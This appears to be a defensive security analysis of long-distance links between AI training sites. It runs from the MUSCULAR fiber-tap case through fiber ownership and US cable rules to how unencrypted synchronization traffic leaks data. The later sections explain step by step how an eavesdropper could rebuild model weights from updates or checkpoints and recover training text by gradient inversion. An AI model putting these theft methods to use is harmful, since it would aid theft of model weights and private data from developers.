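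Outside the United States, the NSA relied on Executive Order 12333, which it calls its foundational authority for collecting foreign signals intelligence. No court had to approve the collection, and the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dianne Feinstein, acknowledged that Congress conducted little oversight of it. The NSA could also presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. That presumption suited cloud services poorly because they copy accounts between continents. In Gellman's example, a person in Boise logs in to an account and reaches a server in Finland, which fetches the data from South America.

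The NSA denied using the order to get around FISA, but John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defended the agency, said the rules under the order were less restrictive. Gellman saw no sign that the agency had broken the law as written.

### The interception point and the carrier

The slides show only that the access point was in the United Kingdom. BusinessTech's *Google, Yahoo tapped by NSA spying* repeats the *Post*'s report that an unnamed telecommunications provider relayed the traffic through a cable or switch that the agencies could access. Nick McKeown, a networking expert at Stanford, suggested three possible methods: a clip-on device, a splitter, or a remote login to a switch or router that could redirect the data. Nobody has published conclusive evidence of which method the agencies used.

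Among the carriers, suspicion fell mostly on Level 3, an American company whose cables Google used. For *N.S.A. May Have Hit Internet Companies at a Weak Spot*, Perlroth and Markoff (2013) asked Level 3 whether it had given the NSA or its partners access to the two companies' data. Level 3 did not answer directly, but said it gave governments access to customer data only when local law compelled it to. Perlroth and Markoff concluded that nobody could say for certain how the NSA had obtained the traffic.

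Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Open Rights Group's *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020) reproduces a list from the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of carriers that cooperated with the British authorities. The list includes Level 3, under the code name LITTLE, but doesn't connect the company to MUSCULAR. The evidence against a connection is the NSA's reply to the security researcher Runa Sandvik, who had requested its contracts with Level 3. The agency told her in May 2014 that it had found none. Sandvik appealed, arguing in *NSA contracts with Level 3 Communications* that the search had been inadequate. Even a thorough search might have found nothing, because any arrangement in Britain would more likely have been with GCHQ.

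GCHQ had such arrangements with carriers. The Intercept (2014) reported that the British government paid Cable & Wireless more than £5 million as part of an annual lease for access to cables, and that a GCHQ employee was assigned to work full time inside the company. These arrangements were for other cable taps, but they make a cooperating carrier the most plausible explanation for MUSCULAR too.

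### Did the NSA "break into" the links?

The *Post* opened its story by claiming that the NSA had "secretly broken into" the main links between the companies' data centers. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, was speaking at a conference that day and had not seen the story. He answered that the NSA was not authorized to go into companies' data centers and had to "go through a court process". The Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) noted that the leaked documents were about the fiber between data centers, so Alexander had denied something the *Post* never claimed.

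The NSA's more careful written statement denied collecting "vast quantities" of Americans' data in this way or using the executive order to evade FISA. Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks* observed that the agency did not deny tapping the links. In a second statement, on 31 October, the NSA said that American providers' communications travel over the same "information super highways" as those of other companies. In a speech that day, Alexander went a little further, saying that the collection was "not targeted against a company" and that these were flows "you would expect our agency to go after" (Pellerin, 2013, *Alexander*). He came close to admitting that the NSA collected the traffic but did not confirm the program by name.

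Google first said it was "troubled" by the allegations and unaware of any such activity. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, then said the company was "outraged" that the government had intercepted data from its private fiber, and called for reform. Yahoo said it had strict controls at its data centers and had given no government agency access to them. Yahoo's statement was probably true, but the tap was outside the data centers. GCHQ declined to comment.

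The documents indicate that the agencies copied Google's and Yahoo's private traffic without the companies' knowledge. "Broke into" is accurate only in a loose sense. Alex Stamos, then a security consultant in San Francisco, said there was no evidence that the agencies had broken into servers. If a carrier gave GCHQ access to its own cable or switch, the agencies may not have broken into anything. Even so, Google and Yahoo had not consented, and they lost the same data as they would have in a break-in.

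### How encryption between data centers spread

Google had begun to encrypt these links before the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, and sped up the work afterward. In September, weeks before the MUSCULAR story, its head of security engineering, Eric Grosse, called the effort "an arms race" with government agencies. The MUSCULAR story probably made the work more urgent. By late November, Google and Yahoo had both said they were encrypting traffic between their data centers.

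Yahoo started later. It had announced no such plans when the story broke, but on 18 November it promised to encrypt all traffic between its data centers by the end of March 2014. Stamos, who had since joined Yahoo as its head of security, reported that it had met this deadline.

Microsoft was still considering encryption between its data centers in November 2013. In December it committed to encrypting customer data on those links by the end of 2014, and it compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", a term that security specialists normally use for skilled hackers working for a state. Encryption between data centers has since become standard at the largest cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft now encrypt customer traffic before it leaves their buildings for another data center. These commitments cover general cloud networks, and they don't show how well a dedicated training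 link with far more bandwidth is protected.

### How far the case applies to training links

MUSCULAR shows that intelligence agencies will tap a company's internal traffic when its buildings are too well defended, and will write special software to decode it. It also shows that having exclusive use of a fiber does little to help an owner detect a tap. This one operated for more than four years, at two companies with excellent engineers, before a leak exposed it.

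An unencrypted training link would have the same weakness. User data at least arrived at Google encrypted, but weights and gradients originate inside a site, so they are unprotected unless the developer encrypts them before they leave.

However, the agencies had an advantage that a foreign attacker would often lack. GCHQ was working on its own territory, where it could pay carriers or rely on British law, and the NSA was its closest ally. China has no comparable power over a carrier between Wisconsin and Atlanta, so it would have to get in secretly. A developer whose link crosses a country that wants its model is in a position closer to Google's and Yahoo's.

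Low-communication training makes a link easier to tap as well as cheaper to run, because there is less data to collect. MUSCULAR's 20 Gbps was less than a two-thousandth of what one fiber pair carries on Meta's new routes, but it would have been more than enough for any of the 2 to 5 Gbps connections in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo. At 20 Gbps, a complete copy of a model with 340 billion weights takes about four and a half minutes to collect.

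Nothing in the case suggests that the agencies could read properly encrypted links, and they were not looking for model weights. As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have stolen synchronization traffic from a training run. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because long-distance training links are new (Microsoft's Atlanta site has been open for little more than a year) and neither Google nor Yahoo discovered MUSCULAR on its own.

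## Who owns and can touch the route between two sites

The NSA and GCHQ got into Google's and Yahoo's links even though the companies had exclusive use of the fiber, most likely because a carrier had access to the same route. The number of outsiders who can reach the light or the equipment on a link between training sites depends mainly on whether the developer owns the cable, leases dark fiber in someone else's cable, or buys a lit service.

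### One long route, taken apart

The fiber between NVIDIA's test sites in Chicago and Ashburn is probably about 2,000 km long. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) reports that operators place an amplifier every 60 to 100 km on such routes, so this one would have about 20 to 33 amplifier huts. Some very long routes also have *regeneration sites*, where equipment converts the light into electrical signals, cleans them up and retransmits them with another laser. Anyone who controls that equipment has the data in a convenient form, though it is still encrypted if the developer encrypted it.

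Between the huts, the cable usually follows a road, a railway or a power line. Digging the trench costs far more than the fiber, so builders lay hundreds or even thousands of fiber pairs at once and sell or lease what they don't need. A developer's pair may therefore share a duct, or even a cable, with other companies' fibers. A crew that opens the cable to repair one customer's fiber can reach the others too.

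The table lists who typically has access at each point, although contracts differ.

| Point on the route | Own cable | Leased dark fiber | Lit service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission equipment at the ends | developer | developer | carrier, sometimes inside the developer's building |
| Cable and duct | developer's contractors, landowner, others in the duct | cable owner, its contractors, others in the duct | carrier, its contractors, others in the duct |
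| Amplifier huts | developer and its contractors | hut owner, developer, other tenants | carrier and its contractors |
| Regeneration sites | developer and its contractors | building owner, developer, other tenants | carrier and its contractors |
| Network management system | developer, perhaps the equipment maker | developer, perhaps the equipment maker | carrier, perhaps the equipment maker |

Patel and colleagues report that large cloud companies prefer to build their own long-distance networks and deal directly with equipment makers and construction firms. This removes the carrier from the route, but the contractors who dig, splice and repair still have access to it. The company also rarely owns the land, so the railway or highway authority keeps its right to enter.

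Dark fiber often comes with an *indefeasible right of use* (IRU), a long-term exclusive right to particular fibers in a cable that someone else owns. For undersea cables, the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026) puts ordinary leases at one to five years and IRUs at 10 to 20. The buyer pays most of the price up front and contributes to maintenance, but the cable's owner still repairs it and knows which fiber belongs to whom. On land, the customer's amplifiers are commonly in rented racks in the owner's huts, where other tenants' technicians also work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that the biggest cloud companies could use the large stock of unused dark fiber in the United States for long-distance training.

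With a lit service, the carrier's staff control everything between the two handover points. The customer sees a port that accepts data and a distant port that delivers it, but may not know the route between them, which the carrier can change.

Administrators can use a *network management system* to set power levels, tune lasers and switch wavelengths to different paths from a control room, without visiting any of these places. Some optical switches can pass a wavelength on and drop a copy of it at the same time, so an intruder in this system might be able to copy traffic without attaching anything to the fiber. A developer that owns the cable also controls this system, but equipment makers often have remote access for support. Few companies make this equipment. Patel and colleagues named Ciena, Nokia, Infinera and Cisco as major suppliers in 2024, and Nokia has since bought Infinera. A break-in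 at one supplier could give an attacker a way into many companies' routes.

### What the large fiber purchases reveal

Lumen, a US carrier, has disclosed the largest sales of fiber for AI. In August 2024 it told investors that demand from AI had brought in $5 billion of new contracts. The total reached $8.5 billion by November 2024 and passed $10 billion in October 2025. Customers include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In 2017 Lumen, then called CenturyLink, bought Level 3, the carrier that drew most of the suspicion after the MUSCULAR story. Some of today's AI traffic may therefore run through ducts and buildings that once belonged to Level 3.

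Lumen says it sells a custom network made up of existing fiber reserved for the customer, new fiber on old and new routes, and Lumen's own digital services. This includes both dark fiber and services that Lumen helps to run, so readers can't tell from a contract's value who controls the amplifiers or the management system.

Zayo, which provides WhiteFiber's twelve strands, has been privately owned since 2020 and publishes much less about its finances. In its largest recent purchase, Crown Castle agreed in March 2025 to sell Zayo its fiber business for $4.25 billion, according to Crown Castle's filings. When a cable is sold this way, customers keep their fibers, but the new owner has different staff and contractors.

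Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a larger, often repeated figure for Microsoft. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals "north of $10 billion". Microsoft has not confirmed this. The figure is more than Lumen had announced for all of its customers by the end of 2024, so it would have to include other suppliers.

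### What hackers in a carrier's network can see

The Salt Typhoon break-ins show what attackers can gain by controlling a carrier. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that Chinese state hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A White House official later said that nine American carriers were affected.

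The joint advisory of August 2025 traced the activity back to at least 2021. The hackers got into routers mostly through known flaws that manufacturers had fixed but operators had not patched. They changed the routers' settings to keep their access, used built-in functions to capture or mirror traffic, and sent the data out through tunnels. They also attacked routers at the boundary between a carrier and its customers, and used trusted connections to move into other networks. In August 2025, the FBI said the campaign had reached 80 countries and hit at least 200 American organizations.

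The damage a hacker could do to a training link depends on where the data is encrypted. If the developer encrypts everything inside its own site and no one else has the keys, a hacker in the routers of a lit service could not read the weights. The hacker could still see which sites are communicating, how much data they send and when, and could store the encrypted data, delay it, reroute it or shut the link down.

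If the carrier encrypts the traffic, a hacker who has broken into the carrier might reach the keys, or the data before it is encrypted. A carrier's router inside the developer's building could also give the hacker a way into the site's network if the developer trusts the router.

Dark fiber keeps the traffic out of the carrier's routers, so the copying functions that Salt Typhoon used would capture none of it. The carrier's records could still help someone physically tap the fiber, because they show the route, the huts, the customer's fiber numbers and the dates of planned maintenance.

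In December 2024, after the break-ins, CISA urged senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the keys stay on the users' devices. A training link can follow the same principle by keeping its keys at the sites.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the hackers are gone and still depend largely on the carriers' word. AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that their networks were clear, and Lumen said soon afterward that it had removed the intruders and found no sign that they had reached customer data. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, ruled that existing law required carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions. Under new leadership, the commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025, calling it legally flawed and pointing to voluntary improvements by carriers.

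### Routes that leave the country

Every country along a route can have its own interception law. Sweden requires operators whose cables cross its border to deliver the traffic to points where its signals intelligence agency can collect it with a special court's permission. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows bulk interception, and the government can order operators to stay able to remove encryption they applied themselves. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work.

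The United States also has a wiretap law for carriers, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. It doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a customer's encrypted traffic unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. Under both American and British law, then, a developer loses protection if it lets the carrier do the encrypting.

After a cable fault, a carrier may also reroute a lit service through another country until the cable is repaired. A developer that cares which governments can reach its traffic needs a contract that specifies the backup routes as well as the main one.

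Undersea cables that connect the United States with other countries need a landing license under a 1921 law that the FCC administers. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, a cable that stays within the continental United States and its territorial waters needs no license, so the rules do not cover Microsoft's training link between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

### The American submarine cable rules

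In August 2025 the FCC adopted its first comprehensive revision of the submarine cable rules in about 25 years. The FCC now presumes that it should deny licenses to companies controlled by a *foreign adversary*, a category that includes China and Russia. Applicants must certify that they have cybersecurity and physical security plans, and the rules place restrictions on leasing capacity to companies that the FCC considers a threat.

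A second order, adopted in June 2026, extends the licensing system to *submarine line terminal equipment*, which turns the light in the cable into electrical signals and back. On older cables, the owners usually ran this equipment. On newer "open" cables, a customer with dark fiber can install its own, sometimes in a data center far inland. Several customers can also share one fiber by using different wavelengths. The FCC pointed out in its draft of the order that such a customer can run a private international network without owning any cable.

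According to the draft, the owner of terminal equipment can "view, control, or even stop communications traffic", even after leasing the equipment to someone else. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of telecom companies, objected that owning terminal equipment is not the same as operating a cable, citing Microsoft's point that the cable would keep working without the customers' equipment. That may be a good argument about the wording of a 1921 law, but the security concern remains, because whoever runs the terminal equipment handles all the traffic on its own share of the fiber, even if it has no power over the rest of the cable. A developer that uses an undersea link therefore has good reason to own this equipment rather than lease it.

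The AI company Anthropic supported licensing for terminal equipment in a January 2026 filing. In May the International Connectivity Coalition, an industry group that opposed the licenses, wrote to the FCC that Anthropic's comments contained technical errors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* summarizes the adopted order. Owners of terminal equipment receive a blanket license unless they are under a foreign adversary's control or otherwise disqualified. Cable licensees may not use principal equipment that such companies designed, made or assembled, or hire service providers that are under a foreign adversary's control or can access the cable from its territory. Applicants that meet ten security standards,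 including reporting security incidents within 72 hours, can normally skip review by Team Telecom, the group of federal agencies that examines foreign involvement in American networks.

Much of this is not yet in force. The FCC (2026) published the final rule on 27 July, effective 25 September, but postponed many sections indefinitely, including the one where the June draft had put the license requirement for terminal equipment owners. The FCC is still considering further conditions. In August, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked it to make licensees track who owns, services, remotely accesses or can modify the equipment. A developer could ask its carrier for the same list on land, where no landing license would require one.

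The limits on service providers could also affect repair ships. In May 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US officials had warned Google and Meta about S.B. Submarine Systems, a Chinese-controlled repair company whose ships sometimes disappeared from tracking systems. The officials feared that a crew could tamper with a cable during a repair, but the newspaper reported no case of this. Avoiding such ships is harder in Asia, where the nearest available vessel may be Chinese and waiting for another prolongs the outage.

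### Trust in optical transceivers

Under its order FCC 26-50, the FCC now considers a device's chips, modules, firmware and place of production in addition to its brand, as Li (2026) explains in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*. This affects transceivers, and by August 2026 the commission was drafting a ban on Chinese ones. Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's supply, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*.

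As of 10 November, the FCC was still considering a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, citing Reuters. Microsoft had met with White House science and security officials to argue against it, and an industry group warned that a ban could halt data center construction.

Schuman (2026) reports in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* that consultants disagree about how serious the security risk is. A transceiver contains a processor and firmware, so its maker could in principle hide a function in it. The risk depends largely on where the module is. A malicious module on the link between sites could copy only encrypted data if the developer encrypts the traffic before it reaches the module. Modules inside a building often carry unencrypted gradients, but they would need a way to get the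 data past the site's other defenses. Sabotage looks easier than theft, because a hidden command could make thousands of identical modules fail at once. Buying from several suppliers would limit that damage, whether or not the FCC imposes a ban.

### Does owning the fiber make it safe?

A developer that owns the route chooses its path, decides who may enter the huts and runs the management system. It can measure the light from end to end, and its traffic doesn't pass through a carrier's routers. If the route stays in one friendly country, a foreign government would have to break in secretly or recruit an insider. A developer that buys a lit service has to trust a carrier for most of this.

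But no owner can watch 2,000 km of cable and two or three dozen huts all the time. Contractors still open the cable, hackers can attack the owner's management system as well as a carrier's, and a court or government can compel an owner to cooperate. Google and Yahoo were wrong to trust their private links. If a developer makes the same mistake and someone copies its weights, it cannot get the copy back.

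For secrecy, the case for treating every route as hostile is therefore much stronger. A lit service encrypted with keys that only the sites hold protects the weights better than an unencrypted, privately owned cable. The developer still has to trust the encryption equipment and the people who manage the keys, and encryption cannot stop someone from cutting the cable or observing when the sites exchange data. Owning the route helps with those problems and makes it harder to exploit a mistake in the encryption, so it is worth paying for once the traffic is encrypted.

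## What unencrypted synchronization traffic reveals

The most valuable thing an attacker can get by reading every message in both directions on an unencrypted inter-site link is the model. This may take minutes if the sites send each other weights, or weeks if they send only updates and the attacker has to piece the model together. The traffic can also expose some of the training data and the methods used in the run.

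### Copying the weights whole

When weights cross an unencrypted link, an eavesdropper can copy the model by recording one complete exchange. Weights cross the link after every training step in reinforcement learning, and also if a developer shards one copy of the model across sites.

If the syncer's part for a learner runs at another site, Decoupled DiLoCo sends the weights between sites in fragments. A listener sees one of the 24 fragments at each step and has them all after 24 steps. The fragments date from different steps, but this doesn't put the listener at a disadvantage, because the syncer's master copy is the same mixture of newer and older fragments. In the algorithm in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer also replaces one fragment at a time.

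An eavesdropper still has to work out which layer each number belongs to, which requires knowledge of the model's architecture and the software's message format. This takes skill, but the sites repeatedly send blocks of the same sizes, which makes it easier. The agencies behind MUSCULAR did similar work on Google's internal formats.

### Rebuilding the weights from updates

When the sites send only updates, the traffic never contains the weights, but it does contain what a listener needs to work out every change to them. Call the change that the sites actually make after an exchange the *applied update*. Each exchange adds one applied update to the weights, so after *T* exchanges

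final weights = starting weights + update 1 + update 2 + … + update *T*

Here is a model with two weights and a run of three exchanges:

| Exchange | Applied update | Weights afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1.00, −0.50) |
| 1 | (−0.10, 0.20) | (0.90, −0.30) |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.10) | (0.85, −0.20) |
| 3 | (0.02, 0.05) | (0.87, −0.15) |

A listener who has the starting weights and all three updates can calculate the updated weights exactly, as (0.87, −0.15). Without the starting weights, the listener can calculate only the total change, (−0.13, 0.35).

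If the listener misses the second exchange, the result is (0.92, −0.25). The error, (0.05, −0.10), is the missed update with its signs reversed, and it stays the same no matter how many updates the listener adds later. One missing update among hundreds of thousands would probably do little damage to a real model, but the errors from many gaps can add up.

In practice, the sites usually send gradients or, in DiLoCo, differences in weights, which an optimizer then turns into the applied update. The listener therefore also needs the update rule, including the learning rate and any momentum. Momentum increases the error from a missed round, because each update also affects later ones. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the error eventually grows to ten times its initial size.

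Some of the rule is public or is sent with the traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo gives more influence to learners that have processed more text, and each learner reports its step and token counts to the syncer at every step. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word.) The learning rate may not appear in the traffic, but a listener could guess it and check the guess by rebuilding the model and testing whether it predicts ordinary text well.

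Random starting weights are harder to guess, but a listener may not need them. The optimizer AdamW usually includes *weight decay*, which shrinks most weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by four parts in a million, less than 2% of each starting value remains after a million steps. A listener who has every gradient and the exact update rule could therefore start from zeros and come close to the final model.

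A listener can recover the weights much more easily by capturing a checkpoint sent to a rejoining site. The checkpoint contains the current weights and the optimizer state, so the listener no longer needs the starting weights or any earlier traffic, and any errors in the listener's earlier calculations disappear. If a site in the example rejoins after the second exchange and receives (0.85, −0.20), a listener needs only the third update.

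Transfers of full copies of the model may be common. Decoupled DiLoCo describes an experiment in which up to 12 temporary learners joined a permanent group of four, to imitate computing capacity that is free only at certain times of day. Hardware failures can also lead to such transfers. If each chip fails once a year on average, as the paper assumes in its simulations, a run with 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. However, only a learner that has been away for a while needs a full copy.

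### How much a listener has to record

A link that carries 100 Tbps around the clock, about as much as two of Meta's fiber pairs, transfers 1.08 exabytes a day, enough to fill 36,000 disks of 30 terabytes each. At 0.84 Gbps, the rate Google gives for Decoupled DiLoCo, a link transfers about 9 terabytes a day, and three months of that traffic would fit on about 28 of the same disks.

The lower figure is for a model of only 5 billion weights. If each step took the same time, a model a hundred times larger would need about 84 Gbps, or 0.9 petabytes a day, which is still about 1,200 times less than the full 100 Tbps link. Low-communication training makes it much easier for an attacker to record all the traffic and look for the missing parts later.

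An attacker who already has the starting weights and the update rule can apply each update as it arrives and then delete it, instead of keeping a recording. For a model with 340 billion weights, this takes about 2 terabytes of storage for the weights and the optimizer's data. This method reduces only the storage needed, because the equipment still has to receive and decode the full stream in real time.

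With data parallelism, the attacker also has to tap both directions. In NVIDIA's test, each site sent its own total to the other, so a tap on the fiber in one direction would have captured only half the gradient.

### How gradients give away text

*Gradient inversion* is the reconstruction of training data from gradients. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, describe the basic attack as a search:

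recovered batch = the batch *B* that minimizes D(gradient of *B*, observed gradient)

An attacker who intercepts a gradient on an unencrypted link can try to recover the training data that produced it. The attacker runs a random batch through the model, computes its gradient, and adjusts the batch to reduce the distance between that gradient and the intercepted one. This requires the model's current weights, which the attacker must obtain first.

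Most research on these attacks concerns *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model without showing each other their data. The attacker is usually the central server that collects the gradients, but Feng and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper on the connection, who sees the same gradients as the server if the traffic is unencrypted.

The attack can work because a layer's gradient is built from the vectors that enter the layer. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix,

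gradient = sum over all tokens of (input vector × error signal)

Suppose these vectors have three entries and the batch contains one token, with the vector (1, 2, 0). Every column of the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so the attacker can search the vocabulary for a token whose vector points in this direction. With two tokens, the columns are mixtures of two vectors and all lie in one plane, so the attacker looks for tokens whose vectors lie in that plane. With three tokens, the mixtures generally fill the whole space, so the method no longer works because every token in the vocabulary fits.

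The method, which the DAGER attack introduced in 2024, needs a batch with fewer tokens than the model's *hidden dimension*, the number of entries in each of these vectors. Small inaccuracies in the gradient can also make the right token fail the test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a gradual search for the vectors that fit best across 15 layers. In models that generate text, each position depends only on earlier ones, so TIGER can recover a passage one token at a time.

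TIGER scored 92.2 on ROUGE-1 when tested on Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT with eight passages of 16 tokens. ROUGE-1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap in individual words or tokens, regardless of order. TIGER did less well on EmbeddingGemma-300M, in which every position depends on the whole passage. It scored 60.3 there with 16 passages totaling 256 tokens.

GRAB, an attack by Feng and colleagues, alternates between guessing the words and putting them in order. They tested it under conditions meant to resemble real training, where the victim froze the table that converts tokens to vectors and used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. The attack estimates which parts were off while it searches for the text. On BERT-base, an older model with 110 million weights, GRAB scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, with one short sentence per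 batch and 39.7 with 128. At 128 sentences, its score for pairs of adjacent words was only 13.6, so it recovered mostly isolated words.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) handled the longest texts. Its attack first shortlists plausible tokens and assembles them into candidate sentences with the help of a language model. It then computes each candidate's gradient and selects the few candidates whose combined gradients best match the observed one. With GPT-J-6B and 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, SOMP scored 76.4, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. The main results label these scores ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order, but an appendix lists identical scores for smaller batches as ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words. Li and Li also report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, but they show those results only in a chart.

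The attack takes little compute at this scale. With GPT-2, the smaller model, it took 11 to 22 minutes to process a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card.

### From test batches to frontier batches

Large training runs use far bigger batches than those in published tests of these attacks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024, with batches that grew to 16 million tokens. The last column shows how many times larger a 16-million-token batch is than the largest batch with a published score for each attack.

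| Attack | Model | Largest batch with a score | Score | Llama 3 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | BERT-base | 128 sentences, about 1,000 words | 39.7 | 16,000 times larger |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 128 tokens | 92.2 | 125,000 times larger |
| TIGER | EmbeddingGemma-300M | 256 tokens | 60.3 | 62,500 times larger |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | up to 8,192 tokens | 76.4 | at least 2,000 times larger |

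The hidden dimension of Llama 3 405B is 16,384, so its largest batches contain about a thousand times more tokens than DAGER's test can handle. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge that TIGER also loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. Splitting the run between two sites only halves the number of tokens behind each site's gradient, which is far too small a reduction to help the attacker.

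This limit applies to particular methods, so large batches aren't necessarily safe. A batch of 128 film reviews contains far more tokens than GPT-J's hidden dimension of 4,096, yet SOMP apparently still recovered some text. A gradient for Llama 3 405B has 405 billion entries, while the batch has only 16 million unknown tokens, so the gradient could in principle contain enough information to identify them. But nobody has shown a practical way to extract it, and reconstruction scores fall steadily as batches grow. For ordinary pre-training, the risk of someone reconstructing whole documents from gradients looks small.

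Low-communication training makes inversion even harder, because one update combines many batches. Li and Li recovered nearly all of the text, with a ROUGE-1 score of about 95, from updates that covered ten passes over the same few sentences, but pre-training mostly uses new text at every step.

The danger is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small confidential dataset, since the batches can be as small as those in the experiments. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, offers some protection because it trains only small added matrices and so produces much smaller gradients. DAGER can recover at most as many tokens as the rank of these matrices, typically between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit by tampering with the model before the victim trains it, which an attacker who only eavesdrops can't do.

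A thief who has the finished model could also try prompting it to repeat text it memorized. For rare documents that appeared many times in training, this may work better than inverting gradients.

### What pipeline traffic and the recipe disclose

Pipeline parallelism exposes text more directly because the link carries a separate vector for each token, so passages in a batch are not mixed together. An eavesdropper who has the first site's layers can run each token in the vocabulary through them, find the one that produces the first vector, and repeat this for the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 128,000 trials per position. An eavesdropper without those layers would first have to learn how vectors correspond to text, perhaps by guessing which public web pages are in the training data.

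The weights are safer, because they stay at their sites. But if a run spans three sites, a listener on both of the middle site's links sees the inputs and outputs of its layers. With enough of these input-output pairs, the listener could train a substitute that imitates the missing layers, though this would take a lot of computing power and give only an approximate copy. The recordings would also be large. For a batch of 16 million tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,384, at two bytes per number, about 520 gigabytes cross each link in each direction at every step.

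Any of these methods can also reveal how the developer trains the model. Message sizes give clues about the model's architecture, some of which are visible even when the traffic is encrypted. Unencrypted updates show how the learning rate changes and when training becomes unstable. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners' token counts directly give the batch size and the total amount of training data.

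The traffic may even offer clues to the data mix. Feng and colleagues point out that the gradient for the token embedding table can show which tokens are in the batch. A batch of millions of tokens contains nearly every common token, but the sizes of the gradient entries might still indicate, for example, whether the developer has started to use more code.

Reinforcement learning traffic can reveal the most. If GPUs at a remote site generate the answers, both the problems and the answers must travel between sites. Without encryption, an eavesdropper can read them directly, without gradient inversion, and a rival could train its own model on them. The training recipe is less useful than the weights to someone who wants to run the model immediately, but it could help a competitor build its next model.

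### Would noise or secure aggregation help?

Federated learning has two well-known defenses against gradient inversion. One adds random noise to the updates, and the other, *secure aggregation*, sums them while keeping each one hidden. Both can protect training data to some extent, but neither prevents theft of the model.

Adding noise to the updates does not prevent model theft, because the sites apply the noisy updates themselves. Suppose noise changes the first applied update in the two-weight example to (−0.11, 0.22). The sites' weights become (0.89, −0.28), and so do the weights in the listener's copy. Compression does not prevent theft either, since the listener can use the same compressed numbers as the sites.

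How well noise protects training data depends on the attack. When Kalikman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry of the gradient, TIGER still scored 71.1 with one passage but only 19.4 with eight. In a separate test, the model's accuracy on quiz questions hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. They did not test TIGER with noise between 0.001 and 0.01, which might protect the data with little loss of accuracy. SOMP is more sensitive to noise, and its score on GPT-2 dropped to 9.6 with noise of 0.0005, even with a single text in the batch.

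Feng and colleagues found a worse trade-off. They measured the quality of a fine-tuned BERT model on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.77 without noise, 0.74 with the weakest noise they tried and 0.25 with the strongest, yet GRAB recovered a substantial amount of text at almost every noise level. The noise also provided almost no formal privacy guarantee. *Differential privacy* limits how much any single example can affect what an observer sees, and expresses the limit as a number, ε. Developers usually aim for an ε below about 10, but even the strongest noise left it at two million or more.

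Discarding most of the gradient did not work either. When the victim set 99% of the entries to zero, GRAB still scored 85.9 with one sentence per batch, although the model's quality fell to 0.45. Lower precision also offers little protection. Using 16 bits per number instead of 32 reduced TIGER's score on Gemma only from 99.1 to 94.5.

Changing the text before training seems to work better. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, replaced each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar vector inside the model. The strongest attacks then recovered less than 2% of the original tokens, and the fine-tuned models performed about as well as usual. This method relies on a model that has already learned its vectors, so it is probably unsuitable for pre-training, where the model would learn language from the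 wrong words.

Secure aggregation hides each site's contribution behind a secret random number called a mask. Suppose two sites want to add 3 and 5, and have agreed on the mask 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. Neither message reveals the original number, but the masks cancel when the messages are added, leaving 8. Real systems do this for every entry in the update, with new masks each time.

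Secure aggregation does not hide the weights from a listener who sees both sites' messages, because the listener can add the messages and rebuild the weights from the sum. It also protects training data only modestly when there are few sites. With two sites, the attacker only has to invert a batch twice as large. Kalikman and colleagues list secure aggregation among the defenses they have not tested against TIGER.

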